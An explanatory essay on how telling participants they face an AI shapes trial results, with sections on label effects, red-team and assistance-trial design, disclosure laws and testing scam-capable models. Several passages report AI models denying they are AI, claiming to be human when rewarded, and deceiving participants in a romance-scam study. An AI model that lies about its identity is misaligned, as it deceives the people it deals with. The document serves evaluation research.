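An undisclosed AI can also build rapport over a longer period. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants chatted with a human and an AI for seven days without knowing that one was an AI. They reported more emotional trust in the AI than in the human, and a stronger connection to it. Only 22 people took part in the final comparison. Nobody saw an AI label, so the study can't show how much of that trust would remain if the AI were disclosed.

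People who rate an AI's empathy highly may not seek it out. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most earlier experiments assigned people a source of empathy, whereas in ordinary life they can choose one. A rapport score from people who had to talk to a chatbot is weak evidence of how many would have started the conversation.

### How well the explanation holds

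In the table, the effects of AI labels on empathy and closeness are not consistently much larger than their effects on persuasion and advice. This suggests that labels matter even when people don't want someone's attention. A negative number means that the AI label lowered the outcome.

| Experiment | Outcome | Effect of the AI label, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Change in political attitude | Less than 0.15 in either direction |
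| Boissin and colleagues | Drop in an unfounded belief | No significant difference |
| Ballot and colleagues | Drop in a COVID-19 conspiracy belief | −0.30 |
| Reis and colleagues, first experiment | Reliability of medical advice | −0.28 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness | About −0.24 |
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy | −0.34 |
| Zhao | Empathy | −0.47 |

The attention explanation fits some of these results well. In Reis and colleagues' experiments, the label changed how empathic the advice seemed but not how easy it was to understand. Zhao found a clearer effect on caring than on understanding. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI label did not make written arguments about policy less persuasive.

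In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated advice to someone facing a break-up. Labelling the advice as AI-written had no significant effect on ratings of its quality or empathy. Whether GPT-4 or a human had actually written the advice mattered more, and GPT-4's advice scored higher for quality.

But the labels in that experiment were easy to miss, and the researchers excluded 288 people who could not recall their instructions correctly. In a second experiment, with 500 people, they repeated the label on every page with a picture of a robot or a person. This time the AI label lowered ratings of quality by 0.26 standard deviations and ratings of emotional empathy by 0.21. Even in the first experiment, average ratings for every outcome were lower under the AI label, whoever had written the advice.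 Festor and colleagues' results therefore suggest that the label has a small effect rather than none. The effect may be small because participants were reading advice meant for someone else, so nobody was paying attention to them under either label.

People can also benefit from an emotional conversation without believing that a human is listening. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, describe a study in which talking about feelings for 25 minutes helped people whether they thought the partner was an AI or a human. The benefit may have come from putting feelings into words. A trial that measures users' mood may therefore find a smaller label effect than one in which users rate how much the partner cared.

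Attention does not explain the results for medical advice or COVID-19 either. Readers who cannot check a diagnosis may use the label to judge whether the writer is qualified, and those who distrust vaccines may use it to judge whether the source is neutral. The label is even more clearly relevant to pictures. A photograph is evidence because a camera recorded something, so learning that an AI made the picture removes the reason to believe it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations in two experiments.

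A broader explanation is that a label matters when people rely on the source to judge what they can't tell from the content, such as whether the writer cares, is qualified or has an agenda. The label should matter less when people can assess an argument for themselves. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* cites experiments by Ji and Zhang that fit this explanation. An "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, but strong arguments partly offset this effect.

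This broader explanation is harder to refute, because almost any label effect could involve something that people can't check. A direct test would vary how easily people can verify the chatbot's claims, and measure persuasion and closeness after the same conversation under both labels. If the explanation is right, making the claims easier to verify should shrink the label's effect on persuasion but not on closeness.

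### From a trial to real use

A persuasion score from a trial that tells people they face an AI may also hold for an unlabelled chatbot if people would recognise it as an AI anyway, as nearly everyone did in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The score is less reliable for a chatbot that successfully poses as a human. In Ballot and colleagues' experiment, labelling the chatbot as human nearly doubled its effect among people who did not doubt the label. A safety test that always discloses the AI could therefore underestimate how persuasive a covert campaign could be, at least on health topics.

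Knowing the chatbot's purpose may affect participants more than knowing it is an AI. Telling them in a consent form that the chatbot will try to change their opinions could have much the same effect as the warning that halved persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. A trial meant to predict the effect of a hidden campaign would then underestimate it. If an ethics committee agrees, researchers can instead get consent for a conversation about politics and explain the chatbot's purpose afterwards.

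Rapport scores need more care because a trial can overestimate or underestimate rapport in real use. A company that tells testers its companion chatbot is human may expect more closeness than the product will produce once users know it is an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are talking to an AI. Conversely, a trial that tells participants they are talking to an AI may underestimate how attached people become to a scammer's chatbot that they believe is human.

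Scores from completed conversations also leave out people who refuse to talk or leave early. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr required at least two rounds, whereas people in a real campaign could ignore the chatbot. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, 47.5% of people dropped out under the "expert" label and 42.7% under the AI label. Boissin and colleagues' conclusion held when they assumed that everyone who left had kept their original belief. Other chatbot trials can make the same check and report the average effect per person invited as well as per completed conversation.

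## Red-team exercises and trials of AI assistance

In two common kinds of trial, researchers can't hide the AI from participants. In a red-team exercise, participants try to make an AI model misbehave so that its developer can find its weaknesses, and they have to know what they are attacking. In an assistance trial, some participants do a job with an AI tool and others do it without one, and everyone can see which group they are in.

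### What permission to attack changes

Like red teamers, ordinary users and real attackers usually know that a chatbot is an AI, so this knowledge does little to distinguish red teamers from them. It may remove some of red teamers' scruples, since people in the bargaining games felt less guilty about exploiting an AI than about exploiting a human, but it would do the same for real attackers.

Having permission to ask makes a bigger difference. Most ordinary users would never ask a chatbot for dangerous instructions, and those who do may worry about losing their account, about the police or about what could happen if they succeed. A red teamer knows that the developer wants them to ask and that nobody will act on the answer.

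People who are permitted to attack an AI system also receive instructions. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and the rest were automated. Some instructions asked for any harmful behaviour, while others named a single area such as medicine or cybersecurity. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks, and incentives included fixed pay, prize money and appeals to contribute to AI safety. Instructions for people often also prohibited certain actions, a restriction that a real attacker would ignore.

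Feffer and colleagues conclude that the organisers of a red-team exercise choose which risks it covers. If a red team reports no dangerous medical advice, the organisers may have told everyone to look for something else. In simulations, changing only the instructions changed how often attacks succeeded, but the attackers were AI models, so people might respond differently.

### Red teamers and ordinary users on the same applications

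In a pilot of its ARIA programme, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) compared red-teaming with something closer to ordinary use. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. Each application had rules, called guardrails, about what it could tell the user and what it had to withhold. For example, an application that answered questions about television series was supposed to avoid giving away the plot.

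NIST told red teamers to "break" the guardrails. It asked another group, the field testers, to use the applications for a purpose, such as learning about a series without spoilers, until they felt they had the information they needed. So a field tester who got a useful answer was finished, but a red teamer who got the same answer had not yet succeeded. NIST also ran a short list of prewritten prompts through each application.

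Annotators then read the conversations and judged, among other things, whether the application had violated a guardrail. The table gives the risk scores for three applications, where 10 is the highest risk. NIST warns against comparing applications, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Application | Prewritten prompts | Red teamers | Field testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
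| Television guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

All three applications scored worse with red teamers than with field testers, but the gap was small for the travel planner. Its guardrail was against false travel information, which people can receive without trying to provoke it.

The television guide's overall score was worse in field testing (4.29) than in red-teaming (3.55), even though its guardrail score was better. The reversal came from the testers' questionnaires, in which NIST asked the two groups different questions. The red teamers' questionnaire score was based on how many of their attacks had worked and how relevant the answers were, while the field testers' was based on whether the guide was helpful, accurate, complete and satisfying, and whether it had revealed spoilers. Field testers gave it the best possible score for avoiding spoilers but middling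 scores for being helpful, complete and satisfying. The overall scores therefore don't show that ordinary use was riskier, but they show that field testers can notice a problem that red teamers have little reason to report.

The field testers were not quite ordinary users either. NIST describes their conditions as "pseudo-real world", and the instruction to avoid spoilers presumably made them more careful in their questions. NIST also used spoilers as a harmless stand-in for private or dangerous information. People don't need permission to ask how a television series ends, so the pilot can't show how much more willing permission makes them to ask for something dangerous.

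### Why the failure rate is neither typical nor a maximum

A red team's failure rate is the share of its attempts that succeed. To predict how often a model fails in ordinary use, a developer also needs to know how often people attack it and how often it fails when nobody does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot fails in 20% of hostile conversations and 0.1% of ordinary ones, and that one conversation in a thousand is hostile:

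failure rate in use = (0.001 × 20%) + (0.999 × 0.1%) ≈ 0.12%

The red team's 20% would be about 170 times too high as an estimate of the overall failure rate. Focusing on it would also draw attention away from ordinary conversations, which account for about five-sixths of the failures in this example.

The same 20% is not a ceiling on what attackers can do, because an attacker may need only one success and can keep trying. If each attempt has a probability p of working, and the attempts are independent, then

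chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who stops after 50 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, while someone who makes 500 has a 99% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and companies can close their accounts. Still, the results of a red teamer who leaves after an afternoon may be a poor guide to what someone prepared to spend months could do.

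The ARIA pilot gives another reason not to treat red-team results as a maximum. The prewritten prompts produced a worse guardrail score for the meal planner than the red teamers did, although they were not trying to outwit it. (These scores summarise many judgments, so the red teamers may still have found the worst single failure.)

Developers can design a red-team exercise so that its results come closer to an upper limit on what real attackers could achieve. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes giving red teamers at least as much access to the model, and as much information about its safeguards, as a novice attacker would have. Red teamers would also get a score after every attempt and could start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs answers to particular questions and often can't tell whether those answers are correct. The developer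 would measure how much effort the red teamers need to get past the safeguards.

These advantages should make the red team more successful than equally determined novices, but they don't guarantee that the red team will be as determined. The proposal also covers only novices, so an expert attacker might still do better.

### How knowing one's group biases an assistance trial

In an assistance trial, people in the AI group get both the tool and the knowledge that they have it. People in the control group know that they are missing it. If a reaction is any change in performance caused by this knowledge, then

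measured benefit = effect of the tool + reaction of the AI group − reaction of the control group

Suppose a tool raises scores by 5 points. If enthusiasm raises the AI group's scores by another 2 points and discouragement lowers the control group's by 3, the trial will measure a benefit of 10 points. If the AI group instead relaxes and loses 1 point, while the control group works harder and gains 3, the trial will measure a benefit of only 1 point.

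The table lists the most likely reactions, along with two ways in which people's choices about taking part can bias the result.

| What people do | Measured benefit |
|---|---|
| People with the AI expect to do well, so they concentrate harder or rate their own work more highly | Too large |
| People with the AI leave the thinking to it and make less effort | Too small |
| People without the AI feel disappointed and make less effort | Too large |
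| People without the AI work harder to show that they don't need it | Too small |
| The weakest people in the control group drop out | Too small |
| Those who would gain most from the AI refuse to risk working without it | Too small |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls disappointment in the control group "resentful demoralization" and extra effort by that group "compensatory rivalry". Researchers usually can't tell in advance which effect will be stronger, so they can't correct for the two effects just by lowering the result.

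Dropout can make the measured benefit of AI assistance too small or too large, depending on who leaves. Suppose the AI group averages 60 points and the control group 50. If the weakest people in the control group give up, the rest might average 54, and the measured benefit falls from 10 points to 6. *Principles and Guidelines* describes this case but says that the dropout inflates the benefit. That would happen if the strongest people left the control group, or if the weakest left the AI group.

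Effort in the AI group can also change in unexpected ways. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models could help people cause chemical or biological harm, draws on interviews about such trials. Many interviewees said that people given an AI often use it less than researchers expect, and some said that people may also overuse it.

### An AI that did nothing

Researchers can isolate the effect of expectation by telling people that an AI is helping them when there is no AI. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), people solved word puzzles online after being told that an AI would watch them through a webcam and choose puzzles of suitable difficulty. The description raised their expectations and their ratings of their own performance, but it did not significantly change how many errors they made.

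In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) analysed data from 64 people who saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and then chose which of two letters matched it. For half of the 400 trials, participants read on the screen that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress, supposedly measured through electrodes on their fingers. For the other half, they read that the AI was off, but the pace was random throughout.

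On average, people estimated that they would get, or had got, 142 of 200 letters right with the supposed AI on and 130 with it off. Their actual accuracy was 90.07% with it on and 89.35% with it off, a gain of between one and two letters in 200. They also responded slightly faster with it on, in 604 milliseconds compared with 611. Practice made a larger difference to speed, as people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

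Even this small improvement is uncertain. Kloft and colleagues' main analysis used more than 22,000 responses from 58 people, after excluding six who had not done the task properly, and assumed that the supposed AI affected everyone's speed equally. If each person counts only once, the difference in speed is 0.12 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance in a group of that size. The effect also didn't depend on whether people believed in the AI. Only 27 of the 64 said afterwards they had fully believed in it, while 27 had some suspicion and ten did not believe in it at all. If expectation had caused the improvement, the believers should have improved most, though groups this small could hide this.

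Participants' expectations were hard to change. Kloft and colleagues told about half of the participants that the AI had worsened performance and increased stress in earlier users, but these people still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, all 90 participants read the negative description, but people still expected the AI to make them faster. Those who had to pass a test on the description were less optimistic, but only their estimates of how many answers they would get right became neutral. Telling participants not to expect much from a tool is therefore unlikely to remove the bias.

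In these experiments, as with the supposed AI mouse, expectation changed what people said about their performance much more than it changed their performance. But the experiments used simple tasks and lasted about an hour at most. They also didn't test the effect of disappointment, because nobody spent weeks watching others use a tool that they couldn't have.

### Radiologists who knew when the AI was off

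*Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT* (Bercean, Birhala and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of AI assistance in a Romanian hospital where radiologists already used an AI tool. The tool marked the parts of a patient's lungs that COVID-19 had affected and estimated what share of the lungs they made up. During the trial, it did this for a random half of the scans. For the rest, the radiologists saw a notice that the AI's analysis was not available. The paper calls this blinding, but also states that the radiologists were "aware of the assigned arm for every patient".

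Two other radiologists had outlined the affected areas pixel by pixel, which gave the true percentages. The hospital's radiologists overestimated by an average of 9.5 percentage points without the AI and 1.0 with it. Each average came from 38 scans.

Everyone in the department could be given both kinds of scan, so the trial had no separate control group to become disappointed. However, a radiologist who read that the usual help was missing might take less care over the scan, which would inflate the measured benefit, or more care, which would shrink it. The notice can't fully explain the overestimates, because radiologists also overestimated outside the trial. In an earlier experiment, 40 radiologists judged simple images with the affected area already outlined. They overestimated by about ten points more on images designed to mislead the eye than on easier ones.

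The hospital's older records suggest that the trial may have changed how radiologists worked with the AI. In reports from the months before the trial, they had overestimated by 7.3 points, which is much closer to the trial's result without AI than to its result with it, although the hospital apparently already had the tool. Perhaps radiologists paid more attention to the AI's figure once it appeared for only half of the scans. The comparison is only weak evidence, because the patients and the software version also differed, and Bercean and colleagues note that some radiologists chose not to use the AI. If the trial did change how radiologists worked, its results overstate the AI's benefit in routine work. Some of the authors were affiliated with the tool's maker.

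### Programmers who would not work without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, randomised 246 tasks, rather than people, to allow or forbid the use of AI. Sixteen experienced programmers had listed the tasks as work they wanted to do on their own software projects. They predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. A trial that only asked for the programmers' opinions would have wrongly reported that AI saved time.

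The programmers recorded their own working times, so their expectations could have influenced the data. But optimism about AI can't easily explain the slowdown, because it would presumably have led them to report shorter times with AI. They may instead have worked harder when they couldn't use AI, or relaxed when they could. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and concluded that features of the experiment were unlikely to be the main one, though they couldn't rule out some influence. They also labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in detail.

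When the research organisation METR repeated the experiment with newer tools from August 2025, the programmers' knowledge that they might have to work without AI became a much larger problem. METR (2026) reports that more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

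A trial can understate the time AI saves if participants leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours without AI. With AI, nine would take 18 hours and the tenth would take two, cutting the total from 200 hours to 164, or by 18%. If the programmer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Random assignment can't correct this, because the missing tasks were never randomized. Some programmers also left tasks unfinished after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the measured average time without AI will be too short, which again makes AI seem less useful.

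The second experiment included 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten who had also taken part in the first, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new programmers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, but considers the data only very weak evidence of how much larger. It had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to give up AI.

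METR is considering several changes. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade people to accept random assignment, but they cost more per hour and can't cover longer projects. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop people from holding back the tasks that suit AI best, but the fixed tasks might not resemble their normal work. Assigning each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing would also reduce the incentive to hold back tasks, but even more people might refuse to join.

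### Novices in a laboratory

People may find it easier to go without AI on a job they have never done with it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Everyone could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models of the time. They worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

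Hong and colleagues call it "infeasible" to blind the participants, but they blinded almost everyone else. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes, two coordinators with no part in the assessment collected the samples, and the staff who tested them did not know which group they came from. The analysts wrote their analysis code before learning who had used AI. This follows the advice in *Principles and Guidelines* to consider blinding separately for participants, staff, assessors and analysts. Such blinding prevents the assessors' hopes from affecting the results, but it does not address the participants' reactions.

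Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the three core tasks. In the easiest of the three, growing human cells, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059).

The control group had some reason to feel disappointed. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment, and the control group became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that AI would have helped them. People who had the AI became less convinced that it was helping. Yet the two groups gave similar ratings of their effort and frustration, and 64 people in each attended at least 35 sessions. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the study, which may have kept disappointed people from leaving.

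These checks make a large bias less likely but don't exclude it. People may not notice that they are trying less hard, and the groups may have lost different kinds of people even if equal numbers dropped out. Discouragement in the control group would have made AI look more useful than it was, so it can't explain why the trial found so little benefit. Extra effort in the control group could explain it, and so could poor use of the AI. For instance, 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. The low completion rates are a more basic problem, because nine successes in total are too few to rule out a substantial benefit or harm.

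AI helped much more with biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The control group could have widened that gap by getting discouraged and giving up quickly on hard questions. But this is unlikely to have caused most of it, because the AI models alone often did better than the novices who used them, and the models' own scores don't depend on participants' motivation.

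## When awareness is an error and when it belongs in the measurement

Red teamers and people in assistance trials have to know about the AI, but in many other trials researchers can choose whether to tell participants. There is a simple argument for telling them:

1. A trial should predict what will happen when the system is in use.
2. In use, people will know that they face an AI.
3. So the valid trial is one in which participants know it too, and hiding the AI would add an error.

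If both premises hold, the label effect is part of the result. A negotiating program that gets worse offers because it is a program will also get worse offers after the trial, and a company thinking of buying it needs to know that.

The second premise may be true of some people and false of others. Suppose that a share w of the people who will deal with the system believe it is an AI and the rest take it for a human. If these beliefs have the same effect as the labels in a four-cell experiment, then

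outcome in use = w × Y(AI, AI) + (1 − w) × Y(AI, human)

In an invented example, people cooperate 42% of the time with a disclosed AI and 52% of the time with an AI presented as human. If 80% of people in real use know they face an AI, the true rate will be 44%. A trial that tells everyone gives 42%, two points too low, and a blinded trial gives 52%, eight points too high. The disclosed trial comes closer whenever more than half of the people in real use know.

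### Trials of skill

Some trials measure how good an AI is at a task rather than how people will treat it. Reis and colleagues found that people rated the same medical advice as less reliable when it carried an AI label. The lower rating is an error if a hospital wants to know whether an AI's advice is as good as a doctor's, since the text did not change, but it belongs in the measurement if the hospital wants to know whether patients will trust the advice.

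Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared the bargaining skill of people and AI models without having them play each other. They had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Players privately valued most of the colours differently, so a trade could leave both sides better off. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of only AI players. In the three-colour version, the human groups captured 59% of the largest possible gain, and groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o captured 62%.

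No label could have influenced that comparison, but a group's total gain doesn't show how one member would do against different opponents. The AI models tended to make generous offers, sometimes as many as five chips for one. In a group of identical programs, another copy profits from those offers, but among people the same habit might leave the AI much worse off. Measuring its skill against people requires human players, and they can't know what they are playing if the researchers want to exclude reactions to the label.

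### Whether people will know

Outside a trial, people may never see a notice that they are dealing with an AI. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company that builds a product on someone else's model can leave the notice out, and that people stop noticing labels they see often. AI voices also increasingly answer ordinary phone lines, where callers may expect a person and there is no screen to show a label.

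*RealityTest* (2026), from much the same team at the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a survey of 503 people in the United Kingdom. Of these, 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. This shows that doubt is common, but it doesn't give the value of w, because people who were unsure once may usually know which they are dealing with.

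The researchers then gave 784 people in 49 countries imagined conversations and asked what they would say next if they wanted to find out whether the other party was an AI. They sorted the 3,152 replies into five groups.

| Type of reply | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question about identity | Asking whether it is a human or a chatbot | 30.9% |
| Question about personal life | Asking whether it is married | 18.0% |
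| Test of ability | Asking for a video call | 10.7% |
| Attempt to trick an AI | Telling it to drop its instructions and give a recipe | 3.2% |
| No explicit test | Checking the story another way, or ending the conversation | 37.3% |

The paper's summary gives 31% as the share of people who ask directly, but it is actually the share of replies. Each person gave about four, so more than 31% of people may have asked directly at least once. Some replies in the last group also came from people who misunderstood the task and wrote that they would ask, without writing the question. But the researchers had told everyone to find out, and in ordinary life a mildly suspicious person may not bother. Direct questions were rarest in scenarios involving deception. On a dating site, for example, asking could insult a real person.

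Asking a system whether it is an AI may not help much either. The researchers put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models, each playing a role such as a bank's customer service agent. The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. The wording of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model. When the researchers added an instruction never to admit to being an AI, even the models that had done best disclosed it only 3% to 27% of the time.

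A rough calculation combines the two findings. If 31% of suspicious people ask directly and the model discloses that it is an AI 27% of the time, about 8% of them will find out by asking (0.31 × 0.27). If the model discloses it 3% of the time, about 1% will.

A model may also deny being an AI without any instruction to do so. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* tested eight leading models on agentic tasks in 2026. Seven claimed to be human without being told to when the task rewarded it, and all eight concealed that they were AI when told to. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports a milder version of the problem in 16 open-weight models. Models that readily acknowledged being AI under neutral instructions were sometimes much less likely to do so when the researchers gave them a human professional's career.

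These tests measure what models say, not what people conclude. Someone may remain suspicious after a smooth denial, and nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's persuasion experiment recognised the chatbot without a notice. A developer who wants to rely on the second premise therefore has to ask the product's actual users what they think they are dealing with, whether or not the product is labelled.

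### What the law requires

For lawful products, disclosure rules push w towards one. In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the notice must come at the start of the first interaction and that the duty protects professionals as well as consumers. The duty doesn't cover an AI that works in the background or communicates only through a human. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

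The EU has postponed other parts of the Act, which has caused some confusion. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in July and deferred the rules for high-risk systems, but Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the transparency duties took effect in August. The only grace period within Article 50 gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply with a separate duty to mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form.

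The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the rules depend on the state and the product. California's bot law, in force since 2019, is narrower than the European rule. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* shows that it forbids using a bot online to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or sale or to influence their vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

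California added a rule for customer service in September 2026. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), bars a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue from presenting a customer service chatbot as a human. The business must also disclose the chatbot if a reasonable person would probably be misled. The law doesn't apply to channels used only between businesses. Like most California laws signed this year, it should take effect on 1 January 2027.

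Companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user, face stricter rules. New York's law took effect in November 2025 (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026) and California's in January 2026 (Gluck, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, 2026). Similar laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027 (Mayer Brown, 2026).

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists 11 states with AI companion chatbot laws by mid-2026, all of which require reminders that the user is talking to an AI. New York requires a reminder every three hours for all users. California and Oregon require three-hour reminders only for minors, while Washington requires them every three hours for adults and every hour for minors.

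The reminders address a possibility that *RealityTest* describes, which is that companion users who start out aware they are talking to an AI may lose that awareness over time. Only seven of its 356 reports of uncertainty concerned companions or therapy, however. A month-long trial of a companion chatbot, with one notice on the first day, could therefore overestimate how attached New Yorkers will become, since they will keep receiving reminders. The same trial might suit adults in California reasonably well. To reproduce the awareness people will have in use, a trial has to copy the wording and timing of the notices they will see.

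### The first encounter and the hundredth

Even if everyone in real use knows that they face an AI, a trial in which participants know it can still give the wrong answer. Participants who are told that a stranger in an online game is an AI, with a researcher watching and a few pence at stake, have to guess how it will behave, while people who have dealt with AI systems for a living for years have learned this from experience.

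Qian and colleagues suggest that if people recognise that AI negotiators concede easily, they "may rationally adopt more aggressive strategies". They also raise the opposite possibility, that repeated dealings with AI programs that bargain hard could weaken people's own sense of fairness. Both are conjectures, since no person in their study played against an AI. The models they used also date from 2024, and newer ones may concede less.

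The bargaining and cooperation experiments provide some evidence that people adapt. Over the rounds, the bot label made people respond increasingly badly to Harrell and Traeger's always-cooperative partner, but eventually made them respond better to Jiang and colleagues' generous bots. These games lasted minutes or hours, though, so they provide little evidence of where people's behaviour would settle.

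People may also learn an AI system's weaknesses more easily than a human negotiator's. One program can deal with thousands of people, and a weakness that any of them finds will work for the rest until the developer fixes it. They can tell each other about it, as drivers in a city can with a robotaxi that always stops. Far fewer people know a human negotiator's weaknesses. Developers respond, as Waymo did by making its cars more assertive, so the situation that a trial measured may not last.

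Researchers can measure part of this adaptation by giving a random half of the participants several practice sessions with the disclosed AI before the encounter that counts:

effect of experience = Y(AI, AI) with practice − Y(AI, AI) without practice

The partner and the label are the same in both groups, so the difference comes from practice. The AI has to start afresh with each group, or the result will also include the effect of what it learned about the participants. The stakes need to be high enough for people to look for the AI's weaknesses. A few sessions can't show the effect of years of use, but a large difference between the groups would suggest that the first encounter is a poor guide to later behaviour. If results are still changing in the last session, even the experienced group's average may be some way from the long-run figure.

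### A bot that negotiates with suppliers

A European retailer might want to know how much a negotiating bot would save on purchases. The bot would message suppliers' sales staff directly. Article 50 covers these staff even though they are at work, so the retailer would have to make sure they know from the start that they are dealing with an AI.

In California, the new customer service law would not require this, because it protects customers and exempts business-to-business channels. The older bot law might still apply if the retailer used a bot posing as a human buyer to deceive a supplier into a sale, but disclosing the bot would remove that risk.

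For this retailer, the suppliers' awareness belongs in the measurement, and the main trial should disclose the bot. If suppliers give a known AI worse terms, as people did in most of the bargaining experiments, a blinded trial would show savings that the retailer could not lawfully obtain. But even a disclosed trial can overstate the savings if it ends before suppliers learn how the bot negotiates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bot would save 5% if suppliers took it for a human, 4% in the first negotiations if they knew it was a bot, and 2% once they discovered that it gives way after a third refusal. A short disclosed trial would overstate the lasting saving by two percentage points, compared with three for a blinded trial.

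The trial should therefore use real suppliers, the notice they will see in practice and contracts that matter to them, and it should follow the same suppliers through several negotiations. Results for each negotiation would show whether the savings are shrinking. The retailer should also avoid updating the bot during the trial, or at least record when it does, because otherwise it can't separate the effects of the suppliers' learning from the effects of its own changes.

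If the disclosed bot did badly, a blinded experiment could still help explain why. The retailer could have paid volunteers negotiate with the bot or its human buyers in a simulation, with both presented under the same label. If the bot did as well as the buyers, the problem would probably be suppliers' reactions to the AI, and improving its bargaining skill might not be the best remedy.

The answer also depends on how the retailer uses the software. If a human buyer reads the bot's suggestions and writes to the supplier, the AI no longer communicates directly, so the European duty to give notice doesn't apply. Suppliers may then not know that an AI is involved, and a trial of that arrangement should leave them equally unaware.

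### A model that could run scams by text message

A laboratory that wants to know whether its model could run scams by text message needs the opposite design. Criminals will ignore disclosure laws, and they can tell the model to deny being an AI. In *RealityTest*, such an instruction stopped even the models that disclosed most readily from doing so most of the time. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* gave three leading models of 2025 the role of a human friend and asked them in five different ways whether they were AI. None disclosed it in any of the 300 sessions.

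A trial that told participants about the AI would measure how well people resist a scam that the disclosure had already exposed, so it would probably make the model look less dangerous than it is. The argument from use supports hiding the AI in this case, because the people whose behaviour the trial is meant to predict will not know about it.

Researchers can hide the AI without assuring participants that their partner is human. The target of a real scam gets no such assurance and may well wonder whether an AI is writing. In the most realistic trial, researchers don't mention AI, they leave participants as suspicious as they would normally be, and the model denies being an AI if asked.

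The seven-day experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, in which 22 people chatted with a human and a hidden AI, came fairly close to this. Some participants had doubts and asked, and one accepted the AI's explanation that it was typing between work projects. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

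That gap amounts to about six people, and it may not be due only to the AI's skill. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may have wanted one more than the other. Having both partners recommend the same app, or choosing at random which partner recommended which, would have removed this problem. The human partners were also university staff with six hours of training, whereas a real scammer may have months of practice and much stronger reasons to succeed.

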